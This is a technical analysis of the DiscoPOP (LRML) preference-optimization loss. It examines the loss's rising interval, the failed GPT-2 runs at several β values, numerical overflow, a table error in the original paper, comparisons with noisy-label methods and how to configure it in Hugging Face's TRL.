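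| 0.05 | −2.37 to 1.44 | 3.8 | +0.039 | +0.039 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 to 0.14 | 0.38 | +0.39 | −0.30 |
| 2.5 | −0.047 to 0.029 | 0.076 | +1.96 | −1.80 |

At β = 0.5, the first update moves the model towards the chosen answers with the generated code, as in DPO, but towards the rejected answers with the rewritten formula.

The generated code has a more serious problem when β is above 1. For a badly misranked pair, the exponential share is about exp(ρ) and the exponential loss is exp(−βρ), so their product is about exp((β − 1)|ρ|), which grows without limit as ρ falls. At ρ = −10 and β = 2.5, the product is about 3.3 million, while the logistic loss is 25. In the rewritten formula, the share shrinks much faster than the exponential loss grows, so the product is practically zero.

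Lu and colleagues' curves for all nine values of β match the rewritten formula. For β = 5, the vertical axis ends near 100, the value of the logistic loss at ρ = −20. The generated code would give about 5 × 10³⁴ at that point.

Whatever the value of β, every pair starts inside a rise in the LRML loss that is only 0.04 units of ρ wide. Lu and colleagues remark that LRML takes the form of the DPO loss when β is high. This is true on a plot that covers 60 units of ρ, where the rise is barely visible.

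### Mostly negative reviews at β = 0.01

With β = 0.01, the model learned to write mostly negative reviews, although the training pairs favoured positive ones. Its average reward was about 0.15, while every model in the published plots scored above 0.86. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum to the left of ρ = 0.

The width of the rising interval supports this explanation. At β = 0.01 the minimum is at ρ = −11.9, and a pair that starts at ρ = 0 has to reach 7.2 before the loss pushes it further up. By the earlier estimate, the average push at β = 0.05 turns upwards once the standard deviation of ρ reaches about 3. In the rewritten formula this threshold is proportional to 1/β, so it is about 15 at β = 0.01. Until the pairs have spread out that far, the average push is towards the rejected answers, which here are the more negative reviews.

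This can happen even though the loss keeps the same shape in βρ, because the steps training takes in ρ do not grow as β shrinks. With AdamW, the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate, which was the same at every β. An update that moves many pairs across an interval 4 units wide may leave most of them inside one 19 units wide.

LRML trained successfully at β = 0.025, where the interval is 7.6 units wide and the estimated threshold is about 6. The widest interval at which LRML still trains in this setup is therefore between 7.6 and 19 units. This limit would probably change with another learning rate, model or dataset.

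A small fall in ρ could explain the low reward. Suppose half of the starting model's reviews are positive and training changes only this share. For a pair with one positive and one negative review, ρ is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the new share of positive reviews. A share of 15% gives ρ = −1.7, far short of the minimum at −11.9. Real training also changes the wording of the reviews, so ρ on the training pairs may not match this figure.

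This failed run is the most direct evidence that the rising interval can affect training. In that interval the loss pushes a model towards the rejected answers, which the DPO loss never does. Lu and colleagues present the local minimum as a hypothesis and give no values of ρ for this run. A histogram of those values would test the hypothesis further, since many pairs should lie near −11.9 if they were caught in the minimum.

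"Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models" also gives a more general reason for the failures, that the search used only β = 0.05. That explains why GPT-4 had no feedback on other settings, but not why the trained model wrote negative reviews at one end of the range and collapsed at the other.

### Collapse at β = 2.5 and 5

At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and then dropped to 0, and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number"). A computer returns NaN for an undefined calculation, such as zero times infinity. Once a model's weights are NaN, everything it computes is NaN too, and further training cannot repair it.

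Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be "a large gradient in the non-convex part". They propose gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a set limit.

At the start of training, where ρ = 0, LRML's slope grows in proportion to β, from 1.96 at β = 2.5 to 3.92 at β = 5. DPO's slope grows in the same proportion, so LRML's is 1.57 times as large at any β. For badly misranked pairs, both slopes approach β in size, which is larger than either slope at ρ = 0. LRML's slope at the start of training is therefore not unusually large for a loss with the same β.

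The change in slope is unusually abrupt. At β = 5, the push on a pair reverses direction at ρ = −0.024 and again at 0.014. A tiny change in the model can therefore reverse the push on many pairs at once, which could make training unstable. This version of the explanation is more plausible, although Lu and colleagues do not report the gradients from the failed runs.

Clipping may also have been on already. Lu and colleagues trained their models with TRL, Hugging Face's library for preference training. According to the manual page *DPO Trainer*, the library records the length of the gradient before clipping it. TRL is built on Hugging Face's general training software, which clips gradients to a length of 1 by default. Lu and colleagues do not mention the setting, but if they kept the default for the film-review test, clipping at this level did not prevent the collapse.

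### Numerical overflow as another possible cause

A second possible explanation is the way the code calculates the exponential part. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this; it is an inference from the formula and from how computers store numbers.

The standard 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or exp(88.7). When βρ falls below −88.7, exp(−βρ) exceeds this limit and the computer stores it as infinity. The pair's blending weight is too small to store, so it becomes exactly 0. The code then multiplies infinity by 0 and gets NaN.

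Mathematically, the product is almost zero, so the pair should receive the logistic loss. The failure comes from calculating the two factors separately. One such pair is enough to ruin a run, because the software averages the loss over the batch and uses the resulting gradient to update all the weights.

The value of ρ at which this happens depends on β:

| β | Overflow when ρ is below |
|---|---|
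| 0.05 | −1,774 |
| 0.5 | −177 |
| 1 | −89 |
| 2.5 | −35 |
| 5 | −18 |

At β = 0.05, no realistic pair of answers would reach the limit. At β = 5, two answers of 60 tokens each would reach it if the log-probability of each token changed by an average of 0.15, with every change favouring the rejected answer. This is consistent with the results, as training worked at β = 1 and collapsed at 2.5 and 5.

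The spike in the loss is also consistent with overflow. Just before overflow, a pair has a logistic loss of nearly 89, more than a hundred times its starting value of 0.693. A few such pairs would raise the average sharply before the first NaN appeared.

The later loss of 0 may come from how Hugging Face's software logs losses. By default, it replaces NaN losses in the log with the average of the recent valid ones. If every loss since the last log entry is NaN, it has nothing to average and records 0. A real loss of 0 would require the model to rank every pair correctly by a wide margin, which a model with NaN outputs can't do.

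Overflow also depends on the number format. Lu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with nearly the same range as the 32-bit one, but they do not specify the format for GPT-2. The largest number in float16 is 65,504, so overflow would begin at βρ = −11.1, which means ρ = −4.4 at β = 2.5 and ρ = −11.1 at β = 1. Training succeeded at β = 1, so float16 seems less likely. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Numerical instability when finetuning deberta-v3-small* warns that a single overflow in float16 can ruin a whole run.

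### Separating the two explanations

The steep slope and the overflow could both contribute to the same failure. An unstable update might push some pairs far below zero, and the overflow would then make a temporary setback permanent. Repeating the runs with stronger clipping would not show which was decisive, because smaller updates would also keep pairs away from the overflow limit.

A better test would change only the arithmetic. The exponential part can be written as a single exponential:

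exp(log σ(βρ/τ) − βρ)

This is the same function, but the code adds the two logarithms before taking the exponential. At βρ = −100 and τ = 0.05, the exponent is −2,000 + 100 = −1,900, and the result is 0 instead of NaN. The slopes are unchanged wherever the original code works.

If runs at β = 2.5 and 5 finished normally with this version, overflow would be the cause of the collapse. If the loss still spiked and the model still failed to learn, the cause would have to be something else, such as the sudden changes of slope or the learning rate. Another check would be to record the lowest βρ in each batch of the original runs. If overflow is the cause, that value should fall below −88.7 just before the first NaN.

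DPO runs at the same two settings would be useful for comparison. Lu and colleagues list all nine values of β for every loss in the test but do not report how DPO did at the three where LRML failed. If DPO also collapsed at 2.5 and 5, the failure could be explained without LRML's shape or its exponential part. All these checks would take little compute with a model as small as GPT-2.

### What τ controls

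With τ fixed at 0.05, β in LRML sets both how strongly training holds the model to the reference model, as in DPO, and the width of the interval of ρ over which the loss rises. Lowering β to let the model move further also widens the interval that the pairs must cross.

Lu and colleagues recognize this double role and suggest that future work should study losses with several constants that can be tuned separately. They varied β but kept τ at 0.05 in all their own runs. The formula shows what a sweep over τ would change:

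| τ | Slope at ρ = 0, divided by β | Rising interval in ρ at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +6.92 | −0.82 to 0.67 |
| 0.05 | +0.78 | −2.37 to 1.44 |
| 0.1 | +0.02 | −2.3 to 0.2 |
| 0.2 | −0.37 | none |
| 1 | −0.67 | none |

Reducing τ narrows the interval where the loss rises but makes the rise higher. As τ approaches zero, the rise becomes a jump from 0.693 to 1 at ρ = 0. A smaller τ would probably not have fixed the run at β = 0.01. With τ = 0.01, the interval at that β shrinks from 19 units to about 7.5, but the loss rises by 0.24 instead of 0.09. The pairs would still need a standard deviation of about 17 for the average push to turn upwards, slightly more than with τ = 0.05.

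Increasing τ is more promising. Above about 0.11, the rise disappears at every β, and the first update moves the model towards the chosen answers. The upper limit is about 1, because above that the exponential part again grows without bound for misranked pairs. For very large τ, the blending weight stays near one half, which turns LRML into CELL, a loss that did worse than both LRML and DPO on AlpacaEval.

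Training with a value such as τ = 0.2, which removes the rise, would also help to show whether the rise contributes to LRML's results. At β = 0.05, the balance between misranked and well-ranked pairs stays similar: the push on a pair at ρ = −5 is 0.62 times that at ρ = 5, compared with 0.68 times for τ = 0.05. If models trained with the two values of τ performed equally well, the rise would be unnecessary.

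### Choosing β and τ in practice

A β of 0.05 won't suit every dataset. *beta-DPO*, a 2024 paper, reports that the best β for DPO varies with how informative the preference pairs are. Its method adjusts β for each batch during training. If a developer combined it with LRML at a fixed τ, the interval where the loss rises would widen and narrow as β changed.

Many users will also start from a higher β than the search did. In 2024, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* described 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for DPO. As β rises from 0.1 to 0.5, LRML's rising interval narrows from 1.9 units to 0.38, so pairs should leave it sooner than they did in the search. The film-review runs at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 all trained successfully, though 0.5 was a poor setting there.

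Lu and colleagues tested only one combination for a chat model, β = 0.05 with τ = 0.05. At β below 0.025, it makes sense to raise τ above 0.11 or use DPO, because a wide interval where the loss rises with ρ can train the model in the wrong direction. At β above 1, calculating the exponential part in the combined form is better, since it removes one possible cause of collapse and has no drawback. At any setting, if the share of training pairs with ρ above 0 stays below one half after the learning rate peaks, the model is probably learning to prefer the rejected answers.

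## Do doubtful labels collect in the rising interval?

In any preference dataset, some labels are wrong, and some pairs are so close that either label would be defensible. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that such pairs settle at LRML's local minimum. The slope there is zero, so a pair at the minimum no longer affects training. If mostly doubtful pairs settle there, the odd shape of the loss filters them out of training.

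### The check on the film-review pairs

Lu and colleagues found that 1.35% of the pairs they had used to train GPT-2 on film reviews lay between the loss's two turning points. The dataset also includes a score for each review, log p(positive) − log p(negative), calculated with a sentiment classifier. The reward gap of a pair is the absolute difference between its two scores.

The mean reward gap was 0.981 for pairs between the turning points and 3.9 for all other pairs. The classifier's odds that a review is positive differ between the two texts by a factor of 2.7 when the gap is 0.981 and by a factor of 49 when it is 3.9. Lu and colleagues conclude that labels in the interval are probably harder to get right, and that this supports their hypothesis.

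### Two means in the wrong rows

Lu and colleagues also split the remaining pairs into those below the minimum and those above the maximum. At least one of the means they print for these two groups is in the wrong place.

| Pairs | Share of training pairs | Mean reward gap, as printed | Mean reward gap, two rows exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the turning points | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Below the minimum | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
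| Above the maximum | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |
| Overall mean that follows from the three rows | 100% | 1.32 | 3.861 |

Lu and colleagues report an overall mean of 3.861. The rows as printed give 1.32, while exchanging them gives exactly 3.861 and also reproduces the mean of 3.9 for all pairs outside the interval. The margins of error fit the exchange too, because the printed margin is wider for the group with 92% of the pairs (±0.065) than for the group with 6% (±0.045), and the larger group should normally have the more precise mean.

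The mistake is more likely in the means than in the shares. Swapping the shares would correct the arithmetic equally well, but it would put 92% of the pairs below the minimum, which would mean the model had learned to prefer the rejected reviews.

The correction changes what the check implies about the hypothesis. Pairs below the minimum have a mean gap of 1.141, nearly as small as the 0.981 in the interval. Lu and colleagues give a p-value of 4.29% for that comparison, one of four in their table, which is just under the usual threshold of 5%. So a small reward gap is typical of misranked pairs, and being in the rising interval makes the gap little or no smaller.

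One would expect this from almost any preference loss. Training easily separates a glowing review from a scathing one, so those pairs end up with a large positive ρ. Pairs of similar reviews give the model less to learn from, so for more of them ρ stays near zero or falls below it. A model trained with DPO would probably show the same pattern, but Lu and colleagues don't report this breakdown for DPO.

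A broader version of the hypothesis includes every pair with ρ below 1.44, because the loss pushes all of them towards the minimum. They make up 7.57% of all pairs and have a mean gap of 1.11. These figures would need the same comparison with DPO before they counted as evidence for the shape of the loss.

### Bounds in ρ or in βρ

The mislabelled turning points, −2.37 and 1.44, matter here too, because Lu and colleagues also plot the pairs on an axis of βρ. If they applied the bounds to βρ instead of ρ, they counted pairs in a band twenty times as wide as the rising interval, and the 1.35% would give almost no information about the share of pairs in the interval itself.

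The shares suggest that the values are in ρ. If the values are roughly normally distributed, they need a mean of about 55 and a standard deviation of about 37 to put 6.22% of pairs below −2.37 and 92.43% above 1.44. If these figures are in ρ, they are similar in size to the earlier estimates for the chat models. If they are in βρ, the mean ρ is about 1,100. For two reviews of 100 tokens each, token log-probabilities would then have to change by an average of 5.5 in the right direction, which is hard to believe.

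The same calculation shows that a smooth curve with no bump at the minimum fits all three shares, so trapping is not needed to explain them. Trapped pairs would produce a narrow peak around ρ = −2.37, and some would fall just below that value, outside the interval that Lu and colleagues counted.

### Close pairs and wrong labels

The reward gap is an absolute difference, so its size doesn't show whether a pair is labeled correctly. If someone swapped the labels on a glowing and a scathing review, the labels would be wrong but the gap would be just as large. A pair with a small gap can still be labeled correctly.

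The labels in this dataset come from a reward model rather than people, a set-up Lu and colleagues take from *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). If the reward model always preferred the review with the higher score, no label contradicts the scores, and the pairs in the interval are merely close. If the labels were random draws with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the chance of a contradiction is 27% at a score gap of 0.981, 24% at 1.141 and 2% at 4.086. The misranked pairs would then contain many wrong labels, both inside and outside the interval.

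Anyone with the trained model could settle this without further training. The dataset contains both scores for each pair, so they would only need to count how often the chosen review has the lower score in each of the three groups.

### What the minimum does to a wrong label

Even if wrong labels do collect near the minimum, the model may not benefit. LRML treats a badly misranked pair as DPO does, so if the label is wrong, both losses push the model equally hard in the wrong direction. They differ only near the minimum, where LRML stops pushing and DPO continues, so LRML could prevent only the last part of the damage.

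The downward push inside the interval helps when the label is wrong and harms when it is right, but the loss depends only on ρ, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In the failed run at β = 0.01, the minimum may have held back many correctly labeled pairs.

LRML may still cope with noise slightly better than DPO for a different reason. Suppose 90% of judges prefer the first of two answers, and 20% of the recorded labels are then flipped at random. The first answer now wins in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the records. For a model free to choose any ρ for this pair, the average losses are lowest at these values:

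| Loss | Best ρ, clean labels | Best ρ, 20% flipped | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.9 | 20.9 | 52% |
| LRML | 45.9 | 25.8 | 44% |

Noise weakens the learned preference under both losses, but slightly less under LRML. All four values are far outside the rising interval. The difference arises because the exponential part pushes harder on well-ranked pairs. A version of LRML without the rise would keep this small advantage, so a better result for LRML on noisy labels would not show that the minimum had filtered out any doubtful labels.

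### Losses built for noisy labels

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also treats ρ as evidence about labels, but distinguishes wrong labels from close pairs. It standardizes βρ with a running mean and standard deviation. A high value suggests a correct label, a very low one suggests a flipped label, and a value near zero suggests a tie. Each pair then gets a mixture of three losses: DPO, DPO with the two answers swapped, and a loss that is lowest when βρ is zero.

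The third loss most closely resembles LRML's minimum, since it also holds pairs near zero. It has two safeguards that LRML lacks. Cho and colleagues treat the mixing weights as constants during each update, so that the model can't lower its loss by reclassifying a pair. They also begin with ordinary DPO, because βρ carries little information about the labels at first.

In their ablations on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with a DPO model on four test sets. Without the tie loss it won 57.6%, and without the swapped loss 51.6%. When they removed both the initial DPO phase and a rule that limits uncertain corrections, it won only 48.9%. Reversing suspected wrong labels contributed far more than holding close pairs near zero, and correcting labels too early made the method worse than DPO. LRML never reverses a badly misranked pair,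 and it pushes pairs downwards from the first update.

ρ does carry some information about wrong labels. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, a randomly chosen flipped pair received a higher "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen intact pair about 73% of the time. The link between ties and human disagreement is weaker. On a separate dataset with several annotators, the mean tie weight was 0.081 for pairs on which people agreed unanimously and 0.100 for pairs that most of them called a tie.

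They also trained on data with between 5% and 30% of the labels flipped, and compared the results with a DPO model trained on the original labels. At 30%, their method won 61.9% of comparisons, and ROPO, a rival that combines a noise-aware loss with filtering, won 56.9%. Four other losses fell to between 27% and 39%, so a loss designed for difficult data is not necessarily robust to flipped labels. The test set appears to have only 80 questions, which makes each figure uncertain by about 5 points. The table also omits ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels.

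*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives weights for preference pairs that would recover the model trained on clean labels. These weights depend on both how often labels are flipped and how strong the preference is. With no flips, the method reduces to ordinary DPO. LRML has no setting for the noise rate, so it applies the same rule to clean and very noisy datasets.

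The best methods can also be hard to tell apart. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports simulations in which its own method reached a log-loss of 0.545 on clean test comparisons, against 0.546 for a standard statistical model of random label flips. Each method's constants were tuned on clean labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

### Close pairs can still help

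Filtering out doubtful pairs assumes that a model is better off without them. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that this depends on how the pairs are used. They measured how close a pair was by the difference between the ratings language models had given its two answers. With DPO, training on 5,000 close pairs gave worse results than training on 5,000 pairs with wide gaps.

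They then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the clearer pairs, ordered from easy to hard, and afterwards with supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Dropping the close pairs gave a lower length-controlled win rate than fine-tuning on them, so those pairs were still useful.

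The gain depends on the threshold and the benchmark. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold so that about half the pairs counted as close, the win rate fell to 3.8%. On Arena-Hard, their method scored 16.6%, below DPO's 20.4%.

Pang and colleagues also used Argilla DPO Mix 7K, the dataset from the search that produced LRML. With it, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.2%, versus 2.9% for DPO. About half of the dataset's pairs have ratings less than one point apart. By the earlier estimate, only about 2% of pairs would lie in LRML's rising interval after training, so the interval could contain only a small share of the close pairs. If LRML does limit training on some of these pairs, it also loses what the model could have learned from them through supervised fine-tuning.

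The easy-to-hard order did better than a random one, which gives some support to Lu and colleagues' suggestion that a curriculum could help. But Pang and colleagues fixed the order in advance from the ratings, whereas under LRML any order would depend on which pairs left the interval first.

### The missing experiment

Neither Cho and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues include LRML in their loss comparisons, and no published test of LRML on deliberately flipped labels seems to exist. A simple test would be to flip a known share of the labels, train one model with LRML and another with DPO, and compare them on clean data. Adding a third model, trained with the version of LRML that has no rise, would separate the effect of the rising interval from that of the exponential part.

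Random flips affect many pairs with a wide gap between the two options. The model may place these pairs far below the minimum, where LRML and DPO behave alike. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) instead flips a related type of label more often when the two options are close, and describes this noise as more realistic. Flips of that kind should put more wrong labels near the minimum, so they would be the most favorable test of the hypothesis.

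The experiment would use GPT-2 and the film reviews to compare three losses at four flip rates from 0% to 30%, with five runs of each combination. That would take 60 runs, or about 120 GPU-hours, for one kind of noise. If the minimum works as a filter, LRML's lead over DPO should grow with the flip rate, and flipped pairs should be overrepresented near ρ = −2.37. The version without the rise should have a smaller lead over DPO.

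## Use and testing by others up to December 2026

Lu and colleagues posted DiscoPOP as a preprint in June 2024, and it appeared in that year's NeurIPS proceedings. Their code is public, and Sakana AI released the trained model, DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma. The model card links to the code and names the starting checkpoint and the preference pairs. Anyone can therefore evaluate the released model, or repeat the training with a few GPUs. Hugging Face has since added the loss to its TRL library.

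A short search of preprints and the web found no DiscoPOP training runs by anyone outside the original team, so all published scores may come from that team. The search did not cover theses, GitHub issues, the public NeurIPS reviews or later loss searches that might use DiscoPOP as a baseline, so it may have missed smaller tests and written criticism.

Three unrelated methods have names similar to DiscoPOP, and their scores do not measure its performance. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) introduces DPOP, which adds a penalty based on a third answer that the reference model generates. An older method, DPO-Positive, is also abbreviated DPOP. The third is Discovered Policy Optimisation, a 2022 reinforcement learning algorithm found through an earlier automatic search. Chris Lu, the first author of the DiscoPOP paper, also led that work.

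### DiscoPOP as an option in TRL

TRL users select the loss by setting the loss type to "discopop". Hugging Face still listed it among 15 loss types in August 2026, when the latest stable release was 1.10.0. TRL has since reached version 1.13.0, so users of newer releases may need to check that it is still listed.

The documentation says DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval 2.0. This overstates the results on the summaries, where DPO scored slightly higher on three of the four measures. The documentation also calls τ = 0.05 the paper's recommended value, although Lu and colleagues tested no other value.

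TRL's manual page gives no formula for the loss, but it lists a setting for τ, which appears only in the published formula. TRL therefore presumably uses that version rather than GPT-4's original code.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of recipes for reproducing published methods, gives β, τ, the learning rate and the batch size for DiscoPOP. Settings the recipe omits stay at TRL's defaults. The table compares the original chat runs with this recipe and with the result of changing only the loss type.

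| Setting | Original chat runs | *Paper Index* recipe | TRL defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| τ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Warm-up of the learning rate | First tenth of training | None | None |
| Pairs per update on eight GPUs | 128 | 512 | 64 |
| Updates for 7,000 pairs on eight GPUs | About 110 | About 41 | About 330 |

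The recipe uses the same β, τ and peak learning rate as the original runs. Its batch size is 64 pairs per GPU, so it matches the original 128 pairs per update only on two GPUs. On eight GPUs, it would make just over a third as many updates as the original runs. A closer reproduction would use 128 pairs per update, two passes over the data and a warm-up of about 11 updates.

The missing warm-up matters more for DiscoPOP than for DPO because DiscoPOP's first update moves the model towards the rejected answers. In the original runs, the learning rate was still low at that point, but with TRL's defaults the first update uses the full rate, which is twice the original peak. However, the default β of 0.1 halves the width of the rising interval, which then runs from −1.19 to 0.72, so pairs have less distance to cover. It is unclear which effect is larger.

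TRL's training log helps to detect a run that is going the wrong way. It records "rewards/accuracies", the share of pairs with ρ above 0, and "rewards/margins", the average of βρ. With DiscoPOP, both may dip at the start but should then recover. Checking whether pairs are collecting at the local minimum requires the individual values of ρ, because neither logged value would show it.

### Checking an implementation with two pairs

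At least four versions of the DiscoPOP formula are in print: the published formula, GPT-4's code without τ, and the two equations with sign errors. Testing a program on one artificial pair is enough to show which version it computes. The table gives the loss for a pair at ρ = 1, with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.05.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Published formula | 0.874 |
| GPT-4's code, without τ | 0.835 |
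| Equation 4, with a negative weight on the logistic loss | 0.720 |
| Equation 27, with the wrong sign in the exponential loss | 1.050 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.644 |

The published formula and GPT-4's code behave quite differently at TRL's default β of 0.1. At ρ = 0, where training starts, the slope is +0.078 for the published formula but only +0.002 for GPT-4's code. Two people could therefore both report results for DiscoPOP at this β but have used different losses.

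A second pair, at βρ = −100, tests for numerical overflow. The correct loss is 100, but a program that overflows returns NaN in 32-bit arithmetic.

### Combining DiscoPOP with other losses

TRL can also train on a weighted sum of several losses. The supervised fine-tuning loss is a natural addition to DiscoPOP because it directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which neither DiscoPOP nor DPO is guaranteed to do. It would also oppose DiscoPOP's first few updates, at least for the chosen answers.

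Another TRL setting replaces the KL divergence with a different measure of drift from the reference model, and Hugging Face lists DiscoPOP among the losses that support this. The quantity that replaces ρ is still 0 for every pair at the start of training, so the first update still moves the model towards the rejected answers. Lu and colleagues tested neither combination.

Hugging Face explains how to write a custom loss as a small extension of the DPO trainer. Its example computes ρ from the four log-probabilities and returns a hinge loss. A similarly short extension would be enough to implement the version of DiscoPOP that has no rising interval and treats the blending weight as a constant during each update.

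### Why Alfano and colleagues call DiscoPOP complementary

Alfano and colleagues also search for preference losses automatically, and their work is the closest thing to a follow-up. It is not fully independent, because Jakob Foerster co-wrote both papers, and Carlo Alfano and Silvia Sapora, who co-wrote the later one, had already written a paper with Chris Lu, who co-wrote the DiscoPOP paper.

Alfano and colleagues describe DiscoPOP as particularly relevant to their method, but they leave it out of their main comparisons, which cover eight hand-made methods in a physics simulator and four in language models. One of the language-model tests starts from Gemma 7B and uses Argilla DPO Mix 7K with β = 0.05. This is close to the setting of GPT-4's search, so a DiscoPOP run would have fitted in easily.

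Alfano and colleagues replace the logarithm in DPO's reward, β(log π − log π_ref), with an increasing function h, so the reward becomes β(h(π) − h(π_ref)). The difference between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses then goes into a loss f, as in the recipe of Tang and colleagues. GPT-4 kept the logarithm and searched for f, whereas Alfano and colleagues search for h and, in some runs, f as well. They suggest using DiscoPOP as f together with an h from their own search.

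One of their results makes this combination less promising. When they kept the logistic loss and a separate reference model and searched only for h, the search returned DPO. They conclude that the larger gains came from changing f. If the logarithm is the best h, changing h would not improve DiscoPOP. The same result supports Lu and colleagues' decision to search for f.

Their search could not have found DiscoPOP, because it allows only losses that always fall as the reward difference grows. They also prove that such a loss favours the majority's choice. The proof relies on the loss for a pair being lower at ρ than at −ρ for every positive ρ. LRML does not meet this condition for ρ up to about 4.2, though it still favours the majority's choice in the example with 60% agreement.

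### A searched loss that beat DPO in a simulator

Alfano and colleagues could repeat their runs many times because they tested their losses on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot can already walk, and preference training has to teach it to walk without using one leg. The training data are 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, each 1,000 steps long. A simulated judge ranks each pair according to the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward.

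The table gives the average reward of 25 trained robots and its standard error. An agent trained directly on the task reaches 3,900. In the mixed-quality data, the two walks in a pair often come from the same agent. Both losses found by search come from runs on data with 10% of the labels flipped.

| Method | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3528 ± 58 | 2766 ± 89 | 3082 ± 80 | 1519 ± 140 |
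| Searched h, logistic f | 3551 ± 58 | 2784 ± 63 | 3190 ± 62 | 1569 ± 122 |
| Searched h and f | 3701 ± 52 | 3178 ± 59 | 3490 ± 95 | 2074 ± 136 |

Searching for f as well as h raised the reward by 394 points (4.6 standard errors) on mixed-quality data and by 300 points (2.6 standard errors) with 10% of the labels flipped. This is much firmer evidence than a single run of each loss on AlpacaEval, and it shows that an automatic search can find an f that beats the logistic loss. Each step of the search trained 256 agents, more than twice the total number of losses that GPT-4 tried.

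Some of the losses they found share a feature with LRML. Hand-made losses usually push hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, but the loss found on data with 30% of the labels flipped pushes harder as the chosen walk becomes more likely than the rejected one. LRML also pushes well-ranked pairs harder than misranked ones when ρ is close to zero. The resemblance is loose, because LRML returns to DPO's pattern at larger values of ρ, and the other loss compares the two walks without a reference model and includes a term for imitating the chosen walk.

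The losses with a searched f, however, did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect the losses had overfitted to the robot task. The robot data cover most of the situations the robot can encounter, while preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a language model can write, so a loss that keeps pushing the model hard can do more damage to a language model. The search had also shaped each loss only over the narrow range of inputs that occurred in the simulator.

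GPT-4's search took its scores from the language model that the loss was meant for, so the results did not have to transfer from a simulator, but each score was a single noisy measurement.

Alfano and colleagues studied the search results and then designed a new loss by hand, which did transfer. It begins with supervised fine-tuning and gradually shifts to preference training. Its best version had the highest raw win rate in all three language-model tests and the highest length-controlled win rate in two.

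### How much tuning changes the rankings

The language-model tests by Alfano and colleagues also show that the ranking of losses can depend on the dataset and on whether win rates are controlled for length. They compared DPO with SimPO, a method that drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by its length and sets a target margin γ between the two answers. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4's. With Gemma 7B as the starting model, SimPO had the higher raw win rate on Argilla DPO Mix 7K, 32.5% to 30.7%, but DPO was well ahead on another dataset, 37.9% to 27.3%. With length control, DPO was ahead on both datasets.

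SimPO's lead in the first case also depends on γ. At γ = 0 its win rate was 30.5%, just below DPO's, and at γ = 10 it was 33.6%. With standard errors of about 1.6 points, none of these differences is clear.

Other recent papers report effects of a similar size. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) replaced the logistic loss with a hinge loss in DPO and in Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a method that controls whether the chosen answer becomes more likely. A smoothed version of the hinge gave only marginal gains, but its β was too high, so it is unclear whether the shape of the loss or the poor setting limited them. The DPOP paper tried three kinds of penalty and tuned each separately.

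The table gives the change in AlpacaEval win rate in percentage points, with LRML's lead over DPO against GPT-4 for comparison.

| Change | Raw | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, logistic to hinge | +0.2 | +1.35 |
| APO, logistic to hinge | +2.0 | +1.39 |
| SimPO, γ from 0 to 10 | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| DPOP, worst to best penalty | +7.5 | +5.0 |
| DPO to LRML | +2.0 | +2.0 |

The rows use different models, judges and opponents, so they are not a ranking. A gain of 2 points also means more for a model that wins 11% of its comparisons than for one that wins 40%. Still, LRML's lead is within the range of gains that other researchers get by adjusting a constant or replacing one part of a method. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* compares its method with DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, but not with DiscoPOP.

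The best β can also differ widely between losses. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compared DPO with a new loss called MMPO on Llama 3 8B over a range of β. DPO reached its highest length-controlled win rate, 64.5%, at β = 0.01, while MMPO reached 63.4% at β = 0.5. With that result, DPO scored 1.5% lower than MMPO on a set of general ability tests.

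A fair test of DiscoPOP against DPO needs a separate sweep over β for each loss, with several training runs at the best values. DiscoPOP may also need a sweep over τ. Reusing the best β from a DPO run could set DiscoPOP's β to 0.01, the value at which training with it made GPT-2 write negative film reviews. Fixing β at 0.05 for both losses could make DPO perform below its best.
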